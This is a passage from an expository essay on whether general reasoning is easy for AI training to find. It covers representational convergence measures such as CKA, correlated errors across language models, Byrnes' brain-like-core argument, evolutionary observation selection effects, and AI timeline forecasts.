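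Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly for their "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure should be surprising. The test therefore probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that misjudges where the steam is rising will miscount the mugs even if it reasons well.

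## Whether different language models come to reason alike

The leading models now solve many of the same puzzles, but two models can reach the same answer by different methods. If training easily produces general reasoning, separately trained models might also become similar internally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if they differ in design, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of one world, and a good enough learner could recover the same model of that world from either.

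Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of vision models. They suggest three causes. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be capable of representing the best solution. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions.

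They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network that practises telling observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b approaches

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. If a and b each turn up 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50, and the learner represents them as very similar. These probabilities depend only on events in the world, so a learner trained on images and one trained on text would arrive at the same similarities. But the proof requires every image and every text to capture its event completely, which real captions do not. It also covers contrastive learners, not next-token prediction.

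### Two measures on four items

A network represents an item as a long list of activations, which we can treat as a point in space. A given neuron rarely does the same job in two networks, so researchers compare how the points are arranged relative to one another. Suppose three models each place four words on a line:

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Nearest neighbours shared with A | CKA with A |
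|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 50% | 0.99 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 100% | 0.45 |

The neighbour measure is the share of each item's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. In model A, cat and dog are nearest to each other, and so are car and bus. In model B, dog is slightly nearer to car than to cat, so two of the four nearest neighbours change.

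Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes the whole arrangement into account. For each model, one subtracts the average position and multiplies the results for every pair of items. This gives a table K of similarities. Model A's average is 6.5, so its entry for cat and dog is (0 − 6.5) × (4 − 6.5) = 16.25. CKA compares the tables of two models, summing over all their entries:

CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²)

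Models A and B have nearly the same arrangement, so their CKA is 0.99 despite the changed neighbours. Model C reverses the words within each pair, which keeps every nearest neighbour the same but lowers CKA to 0.45.

Each of the four words has only three possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would share a third of their nearest neighbours by chance, on average.

### Does similarity really grow with scale?

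Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models and found a neighbour overlap of only 0.16 out of 1 at most. They leave open whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement. With ten neighbours among about a thousand captioned images, chance overlap for a single pair of layers is about 0.01, so the models do represent the data somewhat similarly.

The growth in similarity with scale is harder to establish, because larger models can score higher by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. CKA scores between unrelated representations rise with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by chance. Two 12-layer models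 have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their images, and recorded the best score each time. They took a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Calibration sets any score below the threshold to 0 and rescales the rest, so a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.08. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

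In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the calibration can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers that match best. If those chance scores grow faster with model size than the best match does, the calibrated score can fall while the real match improves. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

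This leaves global convergence an open question, as Shi and colleagues say. Their evidence is also limited, since two of the four families had only three sizes each. For one family, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap at middle depth, so even the local result depends on how researchers process the activations.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some global structure converges too. It links all of a model's items into the single tree with the smallest total length, and finds that the trees of more capable models have more links in common. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

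The size of the test also affects the scores. Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and still compared ten neighbours. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, because the ten nearest images in a larger collection are closer together and harder to tell apart. Relative to chance, however, the overlap rose from about 2 times to about 14 times. The raw overlap between Pythia models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds hardly changed, so similarity between runs is much more robust to the size of the test than similarity between text and images.

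### Similar representations, different reasoning

Two models can both represent cats as similar to dogs and still reason differently about them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and repeated the main comparison with two larger models. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights.

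To compare representations, Usama and Chang recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and calculated CKA for every pair of models. They measured reasoning less directly, by recording whether each answer was correct and training probes to predict this from the activations. They then split each model's layers where a probe first did better than chance, which they treated as the point of decision.

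The models were more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem and so blend its words in much the same way, whereas on an easier problem each model focuses its attention in its own way. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, but this evidence is correlational, and the hard problems may also have differed from the easy ones in length or wording.

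Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which would make successful models resemble one another. That would support convergence in at least one kind of reasoning, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it.

The similarity between the models' activations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before the point of decision and only 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models represent the input similarly but reason about it differently, which goes further than the evidence. The last layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so their activations could diverge there even if the models had reasoned alike. The recordings also stop before the models write anything, so they miss any reasoning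 in a chain of thought.

A probe trained on one model was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the information the probes relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Because the probes had found so little shared information, this result is weak evidence about whether the models reason alike.

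### Untrained networks are even more similar

Usama and Chang also compared the models with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Average CKA was higher between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), and so was neighbour overlap (59% compared with 44%).

A transformer with random weights still mixes information about the words in its prompt, and a random mixture can preserve much of the resemblance between prompts. Two prompts with the same layout and many of the same words will probably have similar representations in almost any such network. The 800 problems came from four collections with different styles, which would make it easy for even untrained networks to agree on which problems are similar.

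The control therefore shows that a high score does not establish that two networks have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang also attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. The control can't show that, because the same measure can pick up different kinds of similarity. Untrained networks might all represent two long prompts similarly, while trained ones might all represent two problems about percentages similarly. Training could weaken the first shared pattern and create the second, and CKA would still fall. To separate them, researchers could match the prompts for length and wording, then check whether trained networks share any patterns that untrained ones do not.

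### Common origins and common mistakes

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show whether language models came to reason alike independently. Developers train them on much of the same web text, nearly always use transformers, and learn from the same published research. Some models also train on text that other models wrote. If two models carry digits in the same way, they may have found the method separately, or both may have learned it from the same textbooks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware also push AI systems towards similar designs.

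Wrong answers can help reveal such common influences. Good models will agree on right answers however they reason, but there are usually several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

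Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so outsiders can't always tell which models are related.

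However, models can make the same errors without sharing a method. Suppose a tempting wrong option attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. If two models both err, and do so independently, they will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the figure Kim and colleagues found. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, and would account for a larger share of more accurate models' apparent errors.

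Later measurements also found a great deal of overlap:

- On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed the same 3.3% of questions in one set. The average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 0.11%, so a few questions must have defeated nearly every model.
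- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, so agreement among them provides little more evidence than one model's answer.

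How similarly language models respond varies with the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how models' responses deviated from a standard across 62 tasks. The deviations of most models were strongly correlated, averaging 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini models, not necessarily the same versions, had a correlation of 0.74.

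### A comparison that could separate the causes

To test whether networks converge on a way of reasoning, researchers would have to vary the networks' training data, architecture and random seed. They could train small networks from scratch on separate collections of text, such as English letters, Chinese technical writing and computer code, excluding anything written by a language model. On each collection, they could train both transformers and recurrent networks, using several random seeds for each. Li and Webb's transformers and perceptrons already allow a comparison of architectures for one abstract rule, but both were trained on the same kind of data.

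The test should use problems on which different methods produce different errors. Comparing untrained networks would show how much similarity comes from the design and the prompts, and comparing networks that differ only in their random seeds would show how much similarity to expect when everything else is the same.

The researchers could then test whether the networks' internal steps are interchangeable. Huh and colleagues describe model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. To study reasoning, the researchers could train this connecting layer on ordinary text, then use it to transfer an intermediate result, such as "the rule is ABA", from one network to another. If the second network applied that rule to new words, the two would share at least that step. The connecting layer would have to be simple, for the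 same reason that probes do.

If the steps transferred only between networks trained on the same text, the similarity would most likely come from the text. If they transferred only between networks of the same design, it would more likely come from the architecture. Transfer between networks that differed in both text and design would be much stronger evidence of convergence than the agreement of today's commercial models. The main difficulty is that networks small enough to train in such numbers may not learn the kinds of reasoning that make large models interesting.

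## How easy general reasoning is to find

Today's language models have too much in common for their resemblance to show how easily other systems would learn to reason. Their success could still mean that general reasoning is easy to find, but people may mean quite different things by "easy."

### Three meanings of "easy"

General reasoning might be easy to find because the procedure is short, because searching for it takes little compute, or because many different searches reach it. One can be true without the others. A 12-digit code for a safe is short, but someone guessing it may need a trillion tries. On star graphs, the right method is a single backward lookup repeated a few times, but standard training doesn't find it. Language models add using many small rules, which together make a long procedure, yet models from different developers learn similar rules from text. The compute a search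 takes can also depend on where it starts. For example, training on a stack task before text helped a small network learn a chain of lookups that it didn't learn after text alone.

Language models are weak evidence about whether the reasoning procedure is short. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1 70B takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. Much of that presumably stores vocabulary, facts and style, and nobody knows how to separate out the part that reasons. The network design and training method fit in a few pages, but they produce nothing useful until the network has processed an enormous amount of text. The human genome is better evidence. It has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, so the plan for a brain takes up at most about 6 billion bits, shared with the rest of the body. But the genome describes a brain that hasn't learned anything yet, so we should compare it with the network design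 and training method, not with the trained weights.

The computing used in the search is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is nearly 70 times a rough estimate for a human brain over a lifetime, 3 × 10²³. In 2025, 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, so at that price the computing for GPT-4 would cost about $13 million. GPT-4 was poor at unfamiliar puzzles, though, and the models that later solved them had further kinds of training.

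Evolution's search seems to have taken far more computation than training a language model. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed, assuming 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time for a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The low end should probably be 10³⁴, since even their least demanding model of a neuron needs about one operation per second.) Over the year, even 10³¹ per second comes to 3 × 10³⁸ operations, more than ten trillion times as many as GPT-4's training used.

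The comparison overstates how much computation a well-designed search would need. Most natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste. With that much uncertainty, we can't infer much from the estimate about how little computation the search could need.

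Of the three questions, whether many different searches reach general reasoning is the hardest to judge from language models. The models share so much text and design that training them is closer to running one search than dozens. Training on data from automata and other meaningless data is a more independent test, but so far it has helped networks learn other tasks without producing general reasoning.

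### From success to a broad target

The argument from language models to ease has four premises:

1. Language models can reason about a wide range of unfamiliar problems.
2. They acquired this ability in training, and nobody designed it into them.
3. The training was not aimed precisely at reasoning.
4. If a poorly aimed search finds something, the target is probably broad.

If all four are true, other training methods would probably find general reasoning too.

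The puzzle results support the first premise, despite the models' errors on long sums. The second premise is also fairly well supported, although the software around a model can account for much of its score. The third holds better for predicting web text than for later stages of training. Developers now select worked problems for mid-training and reward correct answers in reinforcement learning, which is much closer to training for reasoning deliberately.

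The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Some AI safety researchers defend this premise by arguing that general ability helps with almost any objective, so even a badly built training program rewards it. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads an encyclopedia by mistake, the model will forecast worse than planned but still learn a great deal. Even cheating on tests may require a model to become more capable.

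They add that a capable system corrects many of its own mistakes. If training has taught it to calculate logarithms wrongly, its designs will fail or its results will contradict one another. It can then look for the cause and fix it, even if its developers never noticed the problem. Because such mistakes conflict with facts about the world, the system tends to become more competent whatever its developers intended.

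The first of these points shows that training rewards reasoning, but the star graphs show that this isn't enough for training to find it. The networks trained on queues suggest that not every demanding task teaches something useful. Self-correction requires a system that can already recognise a failure and work out its cause, so it may explain how reasoning spreads to new subjects once a model has some, but not how the model first acquires it.

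### The text came from people who could reason

Human writing contains proofs, arguments, plans and corrected mistakes, so a network trained on it may only have to learn methods that people have already found.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that language models get almost all their power from imitating such text. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language with its own grammar without being taught one. He argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not produce grammar. However, networks can invent simple codes. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported in 2017 that groups of artificial agents, trained together from scratch in a simulated world, began to send one another symbols with interpretable meanings, though these codes fell short of a human language.

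A rough calculation suggests how large the head start could be. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 3 × 10²³ operations each, their brains performed around 3 × 10³⁴ operations, over a billion times as many as GPT-4's training. Hardly any of that thinking went into inventing methods of reasoning that people wrote down, but if even a billionth of it did, the search that people had already done took about as much computation as GPT-4's training.

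One reply is that people also had help. Humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did algebra, and a child today learns it from a teacher. On one account, human intelligence is a general learning method that works with almost any experience. On another, it is a fairly ordinary learning method that becomes general by learning from accumulated culture. If the second account is right, language models have learned to reason in much the way people do, and it would be unfair to discount their success because they had help.

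This reply is a better defense of the models' reasoning than of the claim that general reasoning is easy to find. If culture supplies the generality, people did the searching over thousands of years and the networks learned from the results. Their success would show that general reasoning is easy to learn from a good record of it, which is a weaker and more plausible conclusion.

Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on human text, because they can be rewarded for solutions that no person has written. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at board games by playing against itself, without training on human games. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and language models begin reinforcement learning only after they have learned from an enormous amount of human text. Nobody has yet obtained general reasoning by training a randomly initialized network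 on rewards alone.

### Many designs failed before the transformer

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates neural networks to the 1950s, multilayer perceptrons to 1967, modern deep learning to about 2010 and transformers to 2017. Researchers tried many other designs over those decades and kept the ones that worked. If we look only at the design that succeeded and ignore the many that failed, we may overestimate how likely success was.

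Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a new design has a 0.5 chance of producing general reasoning if reasoning is easy to find, and a 0.01 chance if it is hard. If researchers try one design and it works, the result favours "easy" by 0.5 to 0.01, or 50 to 1. If they try n designs and we learn only that at least one worked, the ratio is

(1 − 0.5ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The last column of the table gives the probability that reasoning is easy to find, assuming "easy" and "hard" were equally likely to begin with.

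| Designs tried | Chance of at least one success if easy | Chance if hard | Ratio | Probability of "easy" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10.4 | 91% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63.4% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

Learning that at least one of 100 designs worked is hardly any evidence about whether general reasoning is easy or hard to find, because at least one success was likely either way. Knowing the number of failures would weaken the case for "easy". If exactly one design had worked, the result would overwhelmingly favour "hard", since an easy problem should have produced about 50 successes.

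But many of the early failures may not have been fair tests. A design that could have worked with 10²⁵ operations would have failed on any computer available in 1990, however easy reasoning is to find. If we count only designs researchers have tested with enough data and computing power, the number of failures falls sharply, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer.

Several newer recurrent networks, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, have roughly matched transformers at predicting text. This suggests that success did not depend on finding the transformer. However, the designers of these networks already knew what a successful language model looked like, and they used gradient descent on the same sort of text, so their results are not independent evidence. Design also matters to some extent, since older recurrent networks fell behind transformers in a well-known comparison from 2020.

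Researchers could avoid the selection problem by choosing, say, ten quite different designs in advance, training them all on the same text with the same amount of computing, and reporting every result. On the numbers above, five successes out of ten would favour "easy" by about ten million to one, and ten failures would favour "hard" by more than 900 to one. Real designs share components, so the true ratios would be less extreme, but even a few such results would be stronger evidence than another success by the design everyone already uses.

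### A simpler core that language models lack

Byrnes thinks the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He locates it mainly in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The genome has to specify it with few genes, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists and that nobody has discovered it.

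Byrnes thinks developers of language models make up for the missing core with vast amounts of computing and engineering. He gives the example of founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue, which groups of people can do unaided. He expects that language models never will, whatever further training or software developers add. In his view, the procedure is short and learning would take few resources for anyone who knew the design, but the design is hard to find. He sees language models as having succeeded at something else, so their success is little evidence on any of these points.

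The uniformity of the cortex is weaker evidence than it seems. Other parts of the brain also shape what people learn and pursue, and the cortex may build a large predictive model of its input, roughly as a language model does. If so, language models may mainly need additions rather than a new learning method. People also needed thousands of years of shared culture to get from hunting to science, so the cortex deserves less of the credit for human reasoning, just as gradient descent deserves less of the credit for a language model's reasoning because the model learns from text.

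Byrnes's estimate of the computing required is more doubtful. He guesses that training a brain-like system to human level would take about a thousandth of the computing developers used for language models in 2022, and could run on a single gaming graphics card. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of the lifetime estimate for a human brain. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would also take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes could be right if most of the brain's activity is unnecessary for intelligence, but then the brain is a weaker guide to the minimum computing needed.

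Another reply is that a simple core exists and language models might find it. Reinforcement learning lets a model combine the small procedures it has learned into long chains of thought, and many trials might assemble the core much as evolution did. But Byrnes points out that people have designed every large-scale learning method in AI so far, through experiment and insight rather than blind search. That is true of methods for training whole networks, though gradient descent does find ways of learning on a smaller scale. Chan's transformers learned to pick up new labels from their context without anyone programming that procedure into them.

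Results since Byrnes wrote count against the claim that language models lack something essential. The leading models now solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas those available when he wrote failed nearly all of them. This doesn't refute his prediction, because neither puzzles nor small games require running a company for years. But if the missing core is what people use to infer an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples, language models either have it now or can infer such rules without it.

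### Evolution found intelligence too

Long before language models existed, the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Evolution is especially relevant here because it had no text to learn from.

However, we would observe our own evolution no matter how unlikely it was. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who can ask how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This observation selection effect resembles the last row of the table, where enough tries make a success uninformative. Here the tries are planets.

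Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* illustrates the effect with the sonar of bats and dolphins. People could have existed on a planet without sonar, so finding it here favours, by 90 to 1, a theory that sonar evolves on 90% of planets over one that it evolves on 1%. The same calculation doesn't work for human intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

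Problem-solving, like sonar, has evolved in animals outside our line of descent. Crows use tools, and one named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses also use tools and have good memories. Our existence required intelligence to evolve in our own line, but not in crows or octopuses, so its separate evolution in them is evidence that their level of intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

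According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. The human and crow lineages split about 300 million years ago, and the human and elephant lineages about 100 million years ago. Since that wormlike ancestor, evolution seems to have produced learning, memory and tool use several times.

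Shulman sets out the three explanations that remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from that ancestor. The hard part may instead be the step from clever animals to people, which we know of happening only once. Or the ancestor may, through great luck, already have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that later animals could extend. The last explanation is hard to rule out. Animals have evolved many kinds of eyes, for example, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins and some control genes inherited from a common ancestor.

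*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how luck's role in the evolution of intelligence could be well hidden. Suppose intelligence needs two modules, one that natural selection can improve steadily and one that appears only by extraordinary chance. Once the rare module is in place, the ordinary one can keep improving for a long time. The dramatic changes would then come well after the lucky step, so someone looking for the hard step by comparing chimpanzees with people would be looking too late in evolution.

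Intelligence may also have evolved less independently in different animals than the family tree suggests. Older fossil data indicate that brains stopped growing relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to grow again only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If so, the ancestors of crows, elephants and people may all have benefited from the same extinction. Octopuses are better evidence of an independent origin because events on land probably affected them less, but their soft bodies leave few fossils to check this against.

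Comparing how brains develop in living animals could help to choose between the explanations. If crows and monkeys solve similar problems with circuits that form differently in the embryo, such circuits probably evolved in more than one way. If they rely on the same inherited machinery, they are more like two language models with the same base design. Different circuits would not settle the matter, because they could still depend on something older, such as the neuron. It would also remain unclear whether a crow's kind of intelligence could be extended to a human level. It might not be, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a general reasoner by improving it, even though such programs beat people at chess.

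### What our own existence tells us

How much we can learn from having evolved depends on an unresolved question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people will exist, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand will, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

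Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms exactly cancels that, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

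The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it favours this view by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so biological evidence favouring the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one would make practically no difference. Many people will see that as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain that there are.

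Under the self-sampling assumption, if we treat our civilisation as a random sample from all civilisations, we can't infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we did, but we can learn something from details such as timing. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about 80% of the way through. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, it should have appeared much earlier.

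The timing of intelligence on Earth also limits how many very unlikely steps could have led to it. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets that complete them all, the chance of finishing within the first fraction f of that lifetime is about fⁿ. For Earth, f is 0.8, so the share of successful planets that would finish at least as early as Earth did is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, and about 1% with 20. The steps would also tend to be widely spaced, so more than one is very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our line separated from that of chimpanzees.

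Together with the evidence from clever animals, this makes many versions of the view that general reasoning is hard to find less likely, particularly those that require a long series of lucky improvements in recent brains. One or two lucky steps, perhaps early ones, remain possible. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption gives the evolutionary argument at most moderate support.

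Language models avoid this problem, because people would exist to discuss them whether or not they had worked. The only selection effect that remains is the selection of successful designs, and researchers can in principle count the failures. Even if evolution and gradient descent have both found general reasoning, they are weaker evidence that it is easy to find than two independent discoveries would be, because language models learned from text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution.

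### Other training methods and forecasts

If general reasoning is easy to find, most training methods that are demanding and varied enough should reach it, including ones that use no human text. Forecasters could then worry less about which method wins. If reasoning is instead easy to learn only from examples of human reasoning, new network designs trained on human text should still succeed, but training in games or simulated worlds alone may fail or take vastly more compute. If the transformer was a rare find, many replacements would fail even with the same text, and we could infer little about other designs from its past progress.

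Byrnes expects brain-like learning to reach general reasoning and language models to fall short of it. He thinks the brain-like method is probably 5 to 25 years away, and that it will go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people in two years or less, using little computing power. Trends in the size of data centres or the scores of language models would then give almost no warning.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also considers what happens if language models fall short, but its timeline stays closer to current trends. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t / (t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that an equally important advance arrives within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which is about 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after a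 little over five years. The essay adds that if language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have and continue from there at a similar pace.

The calculation gives the time until some major advance, which may not be the one general reasoning needs. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the chance that the next one does so within three years falls from 25% to 12.5%. Expecting a similar pace also assumes that the new method would depend on computing power as heavily as language models do, which Byrnes denies.

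Other forecasts depend directly on how much computing the search takes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how the researcher Ajeya Cotra projected the growth of computing power and compared it with five guesses about how much human-level AI would need, such as the amount a human brain uses. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which many people who follow the subject now think is late. Forecasters have also used the computing in evolution's whole history as an upper limit for these guesses. That limit is reliable only if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. If intelligence evolves on only one in billions of planets, repeating Earth's history once would probably not produce it.
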